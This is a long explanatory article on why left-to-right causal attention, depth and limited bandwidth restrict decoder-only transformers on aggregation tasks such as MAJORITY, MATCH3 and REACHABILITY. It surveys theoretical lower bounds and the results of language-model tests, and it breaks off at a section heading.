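# Why reading left to right limits decoder-only transformers on tasks that combine information from a long input

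## How a decoder-only transformer passes information from left to right

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, in a passage. To generate text, a program picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. Most of these networks are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation.

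Their network had two halves. In the encoder, which processed the source sentence, every word could use information from every other word. In the decoder, which produced the translation, a word could use information only from itself and the words before it. BERT, a later network for tasks such as classifying a finished text, keeps only the encoder. The GPT models keep only the decoder, so researchers call them decoder-only transformers. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, counts most modern language models in the same group.

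A decoder-only model applies the left-to-right rule to everything, including the documents, instructions and questions that a user types in. A person who reaches a question at the bottom of a page can reread the page with the question in mind, but the model computes its record of the page before the question comes in and never recomputes it. Several groups of researchers suspect that this makes some tasks harder, but they disagree about how much. Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025), in *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, argue that the rule hinders models that must link facts from several documents. Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, mainly blame the small amount of information that passes accurately between positions in the text, and treat the left-to-right rule as something that makes this worse.

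### Tokens, hidden states and layers

Before the network runs, a small program splits the text into tokens, the units the model reads and writes. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) uses the example "My grandma makes the best apple pie.", which has 36 tokens if every character counts as one and 7 if every word does. Current models use a method between these two. A common word such as "is" is often a single token, while a rarer word splits into segments such as "cious" or "ing".

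The network then replaces each token with a list of numbers and adds to it a second list that marks the token's position. The sum is that position's starting hidden state. In the original transformer, a hidden state had 512 numbers.

A stack of layers updates these states. Each layer computes a new state for each position from the states of all positions, in two operations. Attention lets a position draw on the states of other positions. A feed-forward network, a fixed pair of matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function between them, then transforms each state separately. Attention is therefore the only operation that moves information from one position to another, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Both operations add their result to the existing state, so a state near the top of the stack is a running sum of the contributions of the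 layers below. The original decoder had 6 layers, and OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96.

A forward pass is one run through all the layers. At the end, the model converts the top layer's state at the last position into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Generating each new token takes one forward pass.

### Attention and the causal mask

At each position, a layer multiplies the current state by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each a shorter list of numbers. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score for how relevant the other position is to the first. Softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output at the first position is the weighted average of the values.

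With one row per position in the matrices $Q$ (queries), $K$ (keys) and $V$ (values), and with $d_k$ for the length of a key, the formula is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V,\qquad M_{tj}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } j\le t\\ -\infty & \text{if } j>t\end{cases}$$

The matrix $M$ is the causal mask. Softmax raises the number $e$ to the power of each score, and $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, so every later position gets a weight of exactly zero. Attention under this rule is causal attention. Written out for position $t$ alone, the output is

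$$o_t=\sum_{j\le t}\alpha_{tj}\,v_j$$

where $\alpha_{tj}$ is the weight on position $j$ and $v_j$ its value.

The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka illustrates the rule with the tokens "the cat sat". If the scores at "cat" are 1 for "the", 2 for "cat" and 5 for "sat", then "sat" would take about 94% of the weight without the mask. With the mask, "the" gets 27%, "cat" gets 73% and "sat" gets nothing. A layer runs several of these calculations, called attention heads, in parallel with different matrices. The original transformer had 8 heads per layer and GPT-3 has 96.

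What holds for one layer holds for the whole stack. The starting state at position $t$ depends on token $x_t$ alone. The first layer mixes in the states of positions up to $t$, which depend on tokens up to $t$. The next layer mixes in the results of the first, again only from positions up to $t$, and the feed-forward networks never cross positions. So after any number of layers $\ell$,

$$h_t^{(\ell)}=f_\ell(x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

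Changing token $t+1$, or adding a thousand tokens after it, does not affect the states at positions 1 to $t$. In the sentence "She walked to the bank and launched the canoe," the state at "bank" depends only on the first five words, so no layer at that position can use "canoe" to identify the riverside sense. A later position can infer that sense and store it in its own state, but the state at "bank" stays ambiguous.

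### Why designers accept the restriction

Training adjusts a model's parameters so that it gives higher probability to the token that actually came next in existing text. The mask makes this efficient because one forward pass over a text of $T$ tokens yields $T$ predictions in parallel, each from a beginning of the text of a different length. Without the mask, "cat" could draw on "sat", and the network could copy the answer it is supposed to predict. It would score very well in training, but copying is impossible in generation, when the next token does not yet exist. BERT's training prevents copying in another way. It blanks out some of the tokens and trains the network to restore them, which gives a training signal only at the blanks.

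The recurrent networks that preceded transformers also read from left to right, but they had to finish one word before starting the next. According to Understanding AI's *Why large language models struggle with long contexts* (2024), this kept them from exploiting graphics processors, chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. Recurrent networks also compressed all the text read so far into one hidden state of fixed size, whereas a transformer keeps separate states for every token.

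Left-to-right attention also saves computation during generation. When the model adds a token at position $t$, the sum for $o_t$ above needs one new query and the keys and values of all positions up to $t$. Since earlier states never change, the model can compute their keys and values once and store them. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) sets out this derivation. Engineers call the store a KV cache, and *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) describes it as the model's memory, to which an ordinary model only appends. If attention ran in both directions, each new token would change every earlier state, and the model would have to process the whole text again each time.

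A provider can also reuse stored keys and values across users when their requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions. *Tutti* (2026) reports that this cuts the cost per token by up to about 90%. However, the stored keys and values take up a lot of memory. The company AI21 estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B needs 80 gigabytes to keep track of 256,000 tokens, according to Understanding AI.

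### Direction, depth and capacity

The causal mask lets the last position draw on the state of every earlier position at every layer. The model produces the next token from that position's state, which *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes as the only state it can use for this. The whole input is therefore available when the model produces its answer. If it still fails to combine facts from a long input, the cause may lie in the left-to-right direction of attention, the model's depth or its capacity.

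The mask prevents the states of earlier tokens from depending on later ones. Suppose that a prompt lists five hundred people and then asks how many of them live in Lyon. The model computes the states for the list without any information from the question. Schnabel and colleagues make the general point that whatever the earlier positions compute has to be useful for every possible continuation. This difficulty disappears if the question comes before the list or if the network has no mask.

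Depth limits how many steps can build on one another in a forward pass. Each layer works from the output of the layer below, so a result computed at one position in layer 5 is available to later positions only from layer 6 onwards. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, observed this in a three-layer transformer. They trained it on prompts that mixed five chains of the form "A leads to B, B leads to C" and ended with the starting item of one chain. For about the first 400 training steps, the network guessed among the five possible endings. At around 800 steps, its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%.

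Guo and colleagues then examined how the trained network worked. In layer 1, the network copied into each item's position the item that led to it. In layer 2, the last position found B, and in layer 3 it used B to find C. A chain of $k$ steps needs $k+1$ layers with this method. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of $k$ is enough, but their network did not learn the method that needs fewer layers.

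Larger models show a similar sequence when the facts come from training instead of the prompt. According to *Hopping Too Late* (2024), they resolve the first step of a two-step question in lower layers, then answer the second step in the middle and upper layers. A network without the mask also has a fixed number of layers, so depth limits it too.

A hidden state has a fixed length, which limits how much it can hold. Attention also limits how much it can take in at once, because the weights sum to one and a position that draws on many others receives a blend of them. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledged that this averaging reduces resolution, and introduced multiple heads to counteract it. The bottleneck is the transfer of information into later positions, not storage, since the KV cache grows with the text. Schnabel and colleagues call the amount of information a model can transfer accurately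 its effective bandwidth, and conjecture that it is small. Lee borrows the term over-squashing from research on graph neural networks for the loss that occurs when many signals must pass through a narrow part of a network. According to Lee, this loss is worst at the last position of a decoder-only transformer.

The limits interact. If the states for the list of five hundred people could depend on the question about Lyon, each could store just a yes or a no. Without the question, they have to keep names, cities and anything else a user might ask about, which uses more of the same bandwidth. Experiments can still separate the limits to some extent. Removing the mask from a network relaxes the limit of direction without changing the number of layers or the size of the states, and adding layers mostly relaxes the limit of depth.

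### Two rules in two orders

The two prompts below show how direction and depth differ. Each states one fact and two rules, and the model has to determine whether C is true. The table lists the most information that the state at the end of each sentence can contain.

| End of sentence | Forward order | The state can contain | Shuffled order | The state can contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A is true. | A | A is true. | A |
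| 2 | If A then B. | A, the rule, and hence B | If B then C. | A and the rule, but nothing on whether B holds |
| 3 | If B then C. | A, B, and hence C | If A then B. | A, B, and hence C |

The orders differ only in the middle row. In the shuffled prompt, the rule "If B then C" comes before anything establishes B, so the state at that point will never include B. With attention in both directions, all three rows could include C.

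Suppose that one layer can apply one rule to a fact that the layers below have established. In the forward order, the state at sentence 2 takes in A and gains B. One layer higher, the state at sentence 3 takes in B and gains C. In the shuffled order, the state at sentence 3 takes in A and gains B, and one layer higher it uses the rule from sentence 2 to gain C. Both orders require two dependent steps in successive layers, but the forward order spreads them over two positions, while the shuffled order puts both at sentence 3. If a question follows the rules, the model can also do both steps at the question's position. The network that Guo and colleagues analyzed worked this way, and its method does not depend on which rule came first, although they trained it only on chains in the forward order.

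One rule per layer is a simplification, and it is slightly inaccurate for the shuffled order. The sentence "If A then B" contains both letters, so a single layer could fetch "A is true" by matching on A and "If B then C" by matching on B, and the feed-forward network could combine the three. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calculates how far this parallel matching can go, assuming very large hidden states and an idealized set of rules for what attention can pass on. Under these assumptions, the longest chain that a model with $L$ attention layers can follow in one forward pass is between $2^{L-1}-1$ and $(3^{L-1}-1)/2$ steps, which is between 7 and 13 steps for four layers.

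The lower figure applies to chains in their natural order. The higher one requires a particular scrambled order in which a position can match in two directions at once. So well inside the limit, the order of the premises doesn't affect what the network can do in principle, but close to it, the order can determine whether the last position reaches the answer.

A network's theoretical ability is a weak guide to what it learns in training. A model with dozens of layers has far more depth than a two-step chain requires, yet *Unleashing Multi-Hop Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that existing models answer questions over several documents noticeably better in some document orders than in others.

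### Looser masks, aggregation tasks and chain of thought

In bidirectional attention, every token can draw on the tokens before and after it, so every entry of $M$ is zero. Huang and colleagues give an example in which the answer requires a fact from document 10 of the prompt and then a fact from document 5. The states for document 5 can draw on document 10 in Flan-T5, a Google model with an encoder, but not in Qwen 2.5, a decoder-only model from Alibaba.

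The prefix mask is a compromise. It allows bidirectional attention within the problem text and keeps causal attention for the output. For a problem text of $c$ tokens,

$$M_{tj}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } j\le t\\ 0 & \text{if } t\le c \text{ and } j\le c\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The problem text is complete before the model begins its answer, so a mask can let the problem's tokens attend to each other in both directions without exposing them to the answer. The model can reuse the stored keys and values of the problem text as it writes, but adding a sentence to the prompt would change all of them. Huang and colleagues switched their decoder-only models to this mask and then trained them further.

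An aggregation task is one whose answer depends on many parts of the input, such as counting the people mentioned in the input who live in Lyon or deciding whether most of a product's reviews are favorable. Finding one stated phone number in a long document is not an aggregation task, because the last position needs information from only a few tokens. A model can therefore be good at finding single facts in very long inputs and still do badly at counting over much shorter ones.

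Chain of thought means the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) formally defines it as a number of extra output tokens, which may grow with the length of the input. The model produces each of these tokens with a new forward pass through all its layers, and later positions can then use the token like any other text. On the shuffled prompt above, a model could write "B is true" and then "C is true", applying one rule for each statement, and both statements would come after all the premises.

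## Proofs about how much earlier tokens must hand on to later ones

In May 2025, Schnabel and colleagues published a mathematical model of how much information a task needs to move, to find out which tasks would be difficult if effective bandwidth is as small as they conjecture. Their theorems are lower bounds, which show that no method can do a task while moving less than a certain amount of information. Other researchers have proved lower bounds for transformers with several layers that do not depend on the conjecture.

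### A cut through the input

Cutting an input of $n$ tokens after position $k$ splits it into a prefix and a suffix. The model produces the answer at the last position, so everything the answer requires from the prefix must cross the cut.

There are two ways across. Later positions can take in results that earlier positions have already computed, or they can fetch individual tokens. Schnabel and colleagues put a limit on both and call the result a bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO. It has three parts:

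- The prefix oracle $f$ takes the whole prefix and outputs a summary of $a$ bits.
- The attention function $g$ goes through the prefix tokens one at a time and marks the ones to fetch. Each decision can depend on the token, its position and the entire suffix, but not on the other prefix tokens. At most $b$ tokens get across. If $g$ marks more than that, the method has to work whichever $b$ of them arrive.
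- The suffix oracle $h$ takes the summary, the fetched tokens $G$, the suffix and the position of the cut, and outputs the answer.

A BAPO solves a problem $p$ if

$$h\big(f(x_1\dots x_k),\;G,\;x_{k+1}\dots x_n,\;k\big)=p(x_1\dots x_n)$$

for every input, every cut and every set $G$ that the rules allow. The number $a$ is the prefix bandwidth, in bits, and $b$ is the attention bandwidth, in tokens. A problem is BAPO-easy if some fixed $a$ and $b$ are enough for inputs of every length, and BAPO-hard otherwise. The three parts can be any functions at all, however long they would take to compute, so the lower bounds are about information and not about computing time.

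The causal mask prevents $f$ from accessing the suffix, so one summary has to work for every continuation. Two prefixes can safely share a summary only if they give the same answer for every possible continuation, apart from differences that $g$ can detect by fetching tokens.

In *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers*, Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026) take a different approach and arrive at a similar object, a finite memory that summarizes the prefix for all future queries. They build their theory around this memory, for transformers that round the results of their arithmetic, as real hardware does.

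### Easy and hard problems

The table lists the main problems that Schnabel and colleagues classified. Its last column gives an amount that is enough for each easy problem, and an amount that every method needs at least for each hard one.

| Problem | Input, in order | Question | What has to cross the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| INDEX | Bits, then a position | Which bit is at that position? | 1 token |
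| EQUALITY | Two bit strings | Are they identical? | 1 bit and 1 token |
| DISJOINTNESS | Two sets, written as bit strings | Do they have no member in common? | 1 bit and 1 token |
| MATCH2 | A list of numbers | Does some earlier number cancel the last one? | 1 token |
| Regular language | A string | Does a machine with $Q$ states accept it? | $\log_2 Q$ bits |
| MAJORITY | Bits | Are there more ones than zeros? | On the order of $\log n$ bits |
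| MATCH3 | A list of numbers | Do two earlier numbers and the last one add up to zero? | On the order of $n/b$ bits, with $b$ fetched tokens |
| REACHABILITY | The $m$ links of a network, then two nodes | Does a path lead from one node to the other? | On the order of $m^{1/3}\log m$ bits or $m^{1/3}$ tokens |

INDEX is the abstract form of finding one stated fact in a long document. The position comes last, so it is always in the suffix, and $g$ can use it to mark exactly the right bit without needing a summary.

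EQUALITY takes slightly more work. If the cut falls inside the second string, the prefix contains the whole first string and part of the second, so $f$ can compare these and use one bit to report any mismatch. $g$ then marks any bit of the first string that disagrees with its counterpart in the suffix, and fetching one marked token is enough to show that the strings differ. Without attention, a cut between the two strings would force the summary to encode the whole first string, which takes $n$ bits.

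A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognize in one pass from left to right. Here $f$ runs the machine on the prefix and passes on the state it ends in. For example, the machine needs two states to check whether the number of ones is even, so one bit crosses the cut.

### Why MAJORITY needs a longer and longer summary

To decide whether ones are the majority in 10110010, split after the fifth bit as 10110|010, only the prefix's balance of ones minus zeros has to be passed on to the suffix. The prefix has three ones and two zeros, so its balance is +1. The suffix has a balance of −1, so the total is 0 and ones are not the majority. A prefix of $k$ bits has $k+1$ possible balances, so about $\log_2 n$ bits are enough for any string of length $n$, without fetching any tokens.

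To see why a shorter summary fails, suppose the prefix has two bits, the summary has one, and there is no attention. The prefix's balance can be −2, 0 or +2. One bit has only two values, so by the pigeonhole principle at least two of the three balances must share a summary.

If 01 and 11 share a summary, $h$ receives the same summary and the same suffix, 10, for the strings 0110 and 1110. It therefore gives both the same answer, which is wrong for one of them because 0110 is a tie and 1110 has a majority of ones. The same argument works with the suffix 11 if 00 and 01 share a summary, and with the suffix 10 if 00 and 11 do.

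Attention would rescue this small example, because $h$ could fetch the two bits. The full proof therefore makes fetching useless before it applies the pigeonhole principle:

1. Suppose that some BAPO solves MAJORITY with too little bandwidth.
2. Fill most of the prefix with equal numbers of zeros and ones, and put them at the positions that $g$ would mark, for every suffix that the proof is going to use. These padding tokens are the same in every prefix. Since the method must work whichever $b$ marked tokens arrive, it must work when only padding arrives.
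3. Fill the remaining $m$ positions with $k$ zeros and $m-k$ ones, for each $k$ from 0 to $m-1$. This gives $m$ prefixes with different balances.
4. If the summary has fewer than $\log_2 m$ bits, two of these prefixes share one.
5. Add a suffix that gives the ones a majority of two after one of these prefixes, and at best a tie after the other. Again $h$ receives identical information and gives one wrong answer.

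The theorem shows that the summary needs on the order of $\log n$ bits even if $b$ grows almost as fast as $n$. The same bound applies to finding the median of a list or its most common element, because in a list of bits both are the majority bit.

### Tallies and tasks that depend on later tokens

The proofs for MATCH3 and REACHABILITY use the same method, but the families of prefixes are much larger because of the order of the input.

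In MATCH3, if the earlier numbers are 4, 7 and −1, the answer is yes when the last number is −11, −3 or −6, and no otherwise. The summary must hold enough information to answer for every possible last number. Schnabel and colleagues take a set of $s$ possible last numbers and, for each one, either include or leave out a pair that sums to zero with it. This makes $2^s$ prefixes, and any two of them give different answers for some last number, so the summary needs $s$ bits. They can make $s$ as large as about $n/8b$. Fetching does not help, because $g$ is applied to each token alone, and whether the 4 matters depends on whether −1 is also in the list. In MATCH2 a single earlier number determines the answer, so $g$ can identify it.

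REACHABILITY works similarly. If ten separate paths join ten start nodes to ten end nodes, there are 3,628,800 ways to rewire the links at one stage of the paths, and each matches the starts to the ends differently. The yes-or-no question could be about any start and end, so the summary has to identify the exact wiring, which takes 22 bits.

If the question came first, the summaries could be much smaller. With the start node known and the links listed stage by stage, a summary would only need to hold the current node on one path, which takes 4 bits. In MATCH3, if the target number came first, one bit could record whether the prefix already contains a matching pair. Any remaining pair would have one number on each side of the cut. An appendix by Schnabel and colleagues describes a version of BAPO with several attention steps, where $g$ could fetch the target and then search for a number that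 completes the match, so constant bandwidth would be enough.

Reading the input in a different order would not make MAJORITY easier, because no later token affects what the summary should keep, and a running tally from left to right is already the best method. MAJORITY therefore tests capacity, meaning whether the network can carry a number precisely enough. MATCH3 also tests direction, because the network has to store information from the prefix for questions that turn out not to matter.

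REACHABILITY lies between the two. Putting the question first makes it easy only if the links also come in a helpful order. When they are shuffled, a link near the end of the list can determine which earlier links matter, so a summary at a cut in the middle of the list still has to allow for that.

### Tests on language models in 2025 and 2026

Schnabel and colleagues then tested whether this classification predicts what language models get wrong. In spring 2025 they used a larger and a smaller version each of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5. The models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. Input sizes were about 6, 50, 100 and 200, with 100 random instances for each setting. Guessing would score 50% on every yes-or-no problem.

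On INDEX, EQUALITY and MATCH2, most models did well at every length. On MAJORITY, MATCH3 and REACHABILITY, accuracy was low or fell quickly as the inputs grew, and at length 200 no model did better than chance. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones, but their accuracy also fell with length.

The models did poorly on DISJOINTNESS, although it is classified as BAPO-easy. Schnabel and colleagues suspect that the models had trouble matching up positions in two long strings, because a version that lists the members of each set avoids that step. BAPO assumes perfect knowledge of positions, so it does not account for this difficulty. The INDEX prompts did not have this problem, because each element's position was written next to it.

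The experiments also included more realistic versions of these problems. In two tasks, a model read a set of hotel reviews and had to either find the one negative review, which resembles INDEX, or decide whether most of the reviews were positive, which resembles MAJORITY. In a third task, the model had to follow assignments such as `x3 = x0` through a short program and work out the final value of a variable, a special case of REACHABILITY. Models were much more accurate at finding the negative review than at the other two tasks.

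In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the same three hard problems, with 500 instances at each of six sizes from 5 to 101. They turned reasoning off in GPT-5.2 and set Gemini 2.5 Pro to its minimum of 128 reasoning tokens. Both models' accuracy fell rapidly to chance on all three problems as the instances grew. Models could reach near-perfect accuracy without reasoning on EQUALITY and on finding the largest number in a list. GPT-5.2 also solved almost all of the hard instances when it could write out intermediate steps, so the failure is specific to answers from a single forward pass.

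Models fell to chance on both MATCH3 and MAJORITY, and the MAJORITY result is puzzling. At length 200 its tally takes only about 8 bits, and a hidden state consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. MATCH3 needs a summary that grows in proportion to the list, so if the number of bits were the only limit, models should handle MAJORITY at far greater lengths than MATCH3.

Part of the explanation may be that the test was very strict. Schnabel and colleagues gave the more common bit a lead of one, for example 101 ones against 100 zeros. If an attention head averages the bits with equal weights, it has to tell 0.5025 from 0.4975. A model that can estimate proportions fairly well but not exactly would do no better than guessing. If so, the model is limited by how precisely it can tally the bits rather than by how much room it has to store the tally. Schnabel and colleagues say they do not know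 what causes the limit, and suggest that low bandwidth may even help a model generalize when it predicts ordinary text.

None of these tests isolates the effect of reading direction. All the models were decoder-only, and in MATCH3 and REACHABILITY the decisive number or nodes always came after the list. Putting the target number first would have been an easy way to measure how much of the failure comes from the order.

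### How well the model fits real transformers

Circuit theory gives a reason to doubt that MAJORITY is hard for transformers. Theorists often compare transformers with circuits that have a fixed number of layers and whose gates can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that an idealized transformer with enough blank tokens after its input can compute exactly what these circuits can. Such a circuit solves MAJORITY with a single gate.

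Schnabel and colleagues acknowledge that circuit results describe what a transformer can compute with the best possible parameters, whereas their conjecture is about what trained models do. The bound for MAJORITY requires a bandwidth that grows only with $\log n$. This is tiny, and nothing in the architecture prevents it. The bound therefore predicts failure only if the effective bandwidth of real models is a small constant, as they conjecture, and the evidence for that comes from experiments. The bound for MATCH3 is a stronger limitation, because the required bandwidth grows in proportion to $n$ and would eventually exceed any fixed capacity.

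BAPO also simplifies attention. It is more permissive than a real network in letting $g$ use the whole suffix for each decision and in giving all three parts unlimited computing power. It is more restrictive in letting $g$ fetch only the original tokens, while a real network can fetch results from higher layers. Schnabel and colleagues checked variants with graded attention scores instead of yes-or-no marks, with several attention steps in a row, and with attention that can also fetch suffix tokens. The three hard problems stayed hard in all of them, even when the variants were combined.

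Tomlinson and colleagues later proved that if an input appears twice in a row, a BAPO with one bit of summary and no attention can solve any yes-or-no problem. Wherever the input is cut, at least one side contains a complete copy, and $f$ and $h$ can compute anything. To rule this out, they required that a BAPO of the same bandwidth be able to compute the summary itself. Every problem that earlier proofs had classified as easy or hard stays in its class under the stricter definition.

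The same generosity prevents BAPO from comparing causal with bidirectional attention. Without the mask, $f$ would have the whole input and could compute the answer and pass it on in one bit. Every yes-or-no problem would become easy, including MAJORITY, for which the mask hardly matters. The theorems therefore show that certain tasks need a lot of information to cross a cut when the prefix comes first, but not how well a network of the same size would do without the mask.

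### Lower bounds for networks with several layers

Other work proves limits for transformers themselves, but until 2024 the unconditional proofs covered only a single layer. *Higher-Order Token Interactions via Quantum Attention* (2026) illustrates the usual method on a version of MATCH3. The proof divides the tokens among several people who can only exchange messages. If a small attention layer could solve the problem, these people could imitate it with short messages. The problem is known to require long messages, so one attention layer needs a size almost proportional to the input. The argument does not depend on the mask, and the corresponding bound for several layers is still a conjecture.

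In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved the first such bound for decoder-only transformers with any fixed number of layers. They measure a network's size by $Hdp$, where $H$ is the number of attention heads per layer, $d$ the number of entries in each vector a head works with, and $p$ the number of bits per entry. $Hdp$ is roughly how much information one position can take in at each layer.

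Their task is a chain of table lookups. The input lists the tables $z_L,\dots,z_1$, then a starting value $z_0$, and finally a query $w=(w_1,\dots,w_{L-1})$. The network has to compute

$$i_0=z_0,\qquad i_1=z_1(i_0),\qquad i_{\ell+1}=z_{\ell+1}(w_\ell,\,i_\ell),$$

and output $i_L$. The tables come in the reverse of the order in which the calculation uses them, and every lookup after the first also needs a piece of the query.

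An example for $L=2$ is a prompt that lists each department's manager by year, then each employee's department, then the name Ana, then the year 2019. The task is to say who managed Ana's department in 2019. The entry "Ana: sales" comes after the table of managers, so the model could already look up who managed sales at that entry. But it hasn't read the year yet, so it would have to collect the sales managers for every year.

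Chen and colleagues prove that an $L$-layer decoder-only transformer cannot do $L$ steps of this task if

$$Hdp\le n^{2^{-4L}}.$$

A very small network can do the task with $L+1$ layers. The last position fetches Ana in layer 1, sales in layer 2 and the manager in layer 3. An encoder needs only on the order of $\log L$ layers. It can first bring the query to every table entry, and each entry can then find the next one in the chain. Each entry can jump two steps in the following layer, four in the layer after that, and so on.

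The difficulty therefore depends on where the query appears as well as on the mask. If the prompt put the query first and kept the tables in the same order, every table entry could use the query, and every lookup would still go to an earlier part of the text. A decoder could then use the doubling method too.

### How the proof uses the mask

Chen and colleagues model the network as a conversation among players, each holding one block of the input, with one round per layer. In each round, a player can question everyone whose block comes earlier, and the replies are limited to $2Hdp$ bits for each token in the questioner's own block. The players holding the large early tables can therefore receive a lot of information but don't know the query, while the player holding the query can receive very little because its block is a single token.

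The players who answer also forget each question once they have replied, just as causal attention leaves earlier states unchanged.

For each round in turn, the proof shows that there is a large set of possible early tables that would all have led to the same messages to the later players. Pigeonhole counting keeps this set large enough at every round. After $L$ rounds, the player who has to answer still cannot tell apart many versions of the first table, although these versions lead to different answers.

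The proof fails without the mask, since the early players would then learn the query. Chen and colleagues explain that a similar bound for encoders is out of reach for now because it would also settle famous open questions about circuits with majority-type gates. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) makes the same point, and adds that the decoder-only result avoids this obstacle. Lower bounds for bidirectional networks are therefore scarce partly because they are hard to prove. Encoders still have a real advantage on this task, because an encoder with few layers solves it.

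*ENTP* (2024), an earlier comparison of the two designs, relies on an unproven conjecture about a triplet-counting task. It also proves that each design can compute some functions that the other cannot, so removing the mask adds some abilities and takes away others.

The theorem establishes that the difference between decoders and encoders exists and grows with the length of the input, but the bound is too weak to exclude any network that anyone has built. The exponent $2^{-4L}$ is 1/16 for one layer and 1/256 for two. The original transformer has 512 numbers per state, which take up 16,384 bits at 32 bits each. To exclude a network of that width, the one-layer bound needs an input of at least $2^{224}$ tokens, and the two-layer bound needs at least $2^{3584}$.

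*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) extends this result to models that combine ordinary attention with linear attention, a cheaper approximation. With $L-1$ ordinary layers, such a model still cannot do $L$ steps, even if up to $2^{3L^2}$ linear layers follow each ordinary one. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) adapts the task to find a function that shallow quantum circuits can compute but small decoder-only transformers of fixed depth cannot.

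### Blank tokens and extra depth

Merrill and Sabharwal measured the effect of the mask differently, by proving that a decoder can imitate any encoder with the same number of layers, $\ell$, if $\ell n$ blank tokens follow the input of $n$ tokens. The blanks form $\ell$ blocks, each as long as the input. In each layer, one block does the encoder's work using the block before it. Every position in the new block can use every position in the old one, because the old block lies entirely to its left.

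The proof assumes an idealized form of attention that puts all its weight on the highest-scoring positions. Under that assumption, a decoder can still compute anything it could without the mask, but it needs extra positions after the input to redo the computation. A network that must answer at the last input token has no such positions.

Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* that a transformer needs at least $\log_2(n+1)$ layers to track a chain of $n$ changes, such as an object being moved from box to box. The proof assumes that one layer can connect only directly linked steps. For chains of up to 15 links, the formula gives a minimum of four layers. In a test with such chains, standard transformers reached 49.9% accuracy with one layer, 77.6% with two and 90.9% with three, and needed four or five to reach 100%.

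Fagnou and colleagues then changed the attention formula so that one layer adds up paths of every length. A single layer of this kind solved the task with the causal mask still in place, so depth was the only obstacle in their test.

A BAPO-easy task may still be beyond a transformer of fixed depth. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, report that such a transformer cannot recognize all regular languages, if standard complexity conjectures hold, but that a depth growing slowly with input length is enough. Regular languages are BAPO-easy because BAPO does not count the computation $f$ does to run the machine, while a real network needs layers for it.

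REACHABILITY depends on depth as well as bandwidth. At size 200, the test by Schnabel and colleagues used two paths of 99 links each. By the formula of Fagnou and colleagues, following one path takes at least 7 layers, and GPT-3 had 96. But the small network that Guo and colleagues trained used one layer for every step, which would require 100 layers for 99 links. A 96-layer model that had learned only this method would fail at this length even if it had ample bandwidth and the question came first.

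## Proofs and measurements of signal lost on the way to the last token

In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) studied what remains of the input in the final state, which is the top layer's state at the last position. They proved that two different inputs can produce almost the same final state, which they call representational collapse, and that the final state can barely change when a particular input token changes, which they call over-squashing. They also tested Google's Gemini 1.5 on copying and counting, and measured the states inside Gemma 7B, a smaller Google model with public parameters.

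### Two texts with the same final state

Compare a text of $n$ tokens with a second text that repeats the last token once more, for example 300 ones and 301 ones. Barbero and colleagues prove that the two final states get arbitrarily close as the texts grow. For any margin $\varepsilon$ there is a length beyond which

$$\left\|h_n^{(L)}-h_{n+1}^{*(L)}\right\|_1<\varepsilon,$$

where the star marks the longer text and $L$ is the number of layers. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. Once the gap is smaller than the rounding, the two states are identical and the model has to give both texts the same answer. If the question is how many ones there are, at least one answer is wrong.

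The proof compares the texts one layer at a time:

1. Both texts end in the same token, so both last positions start from the same state. Positional information enters only through the attention scores.
2. The first $n$ positions have identical states in both texts, because the causal mask keeps the extra token out of them.
3. The extra token adds one term to the weighted average at the last position. If every attention score lies between $-B$ and $B$, no weight can exceed $e^{2B}/n$, so the weight on this token shrinks toward zero.
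4. The extra token also moves the last position one step further from everything before it. The theorem assumes that positional information fades with distance, so the shift hardly affects the weights on distant tokens.
5. The outputs of the layer therefore converge, and the same argument applies to the next layer.

The theorem does not specify the length at which this becomes a problem. If scores can reach $B=5$, for example, the limit in step 3 is about $22{,}026/n$, which is small only for very long texts. A network that gives some tokens much higher scores than others can delay the collapse until texts are longer.

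Step 4 is the weakest assumption. Most current models use rotary positional encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that RoPE's effect may not always fade with distance. In their example, the attention scores alternate 1, 0, 1, 0, and a shift of one step turns them into 0, 1, 0, 1. The total difference between the two sets of attention weights then stays near 0.92 however long the text is. But in an untrained one-layer network with random queries and keys, the collapse occurred at similar lengths under several kinds of positional encoding.

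The repeated token also matters because each layer adds its output to the existing state, so two texts that end in different tokens keep some of that difference. Lee says that texts differing only in their last token collapse, but the theorem does not cover that case.

### Counting the paths to the last position

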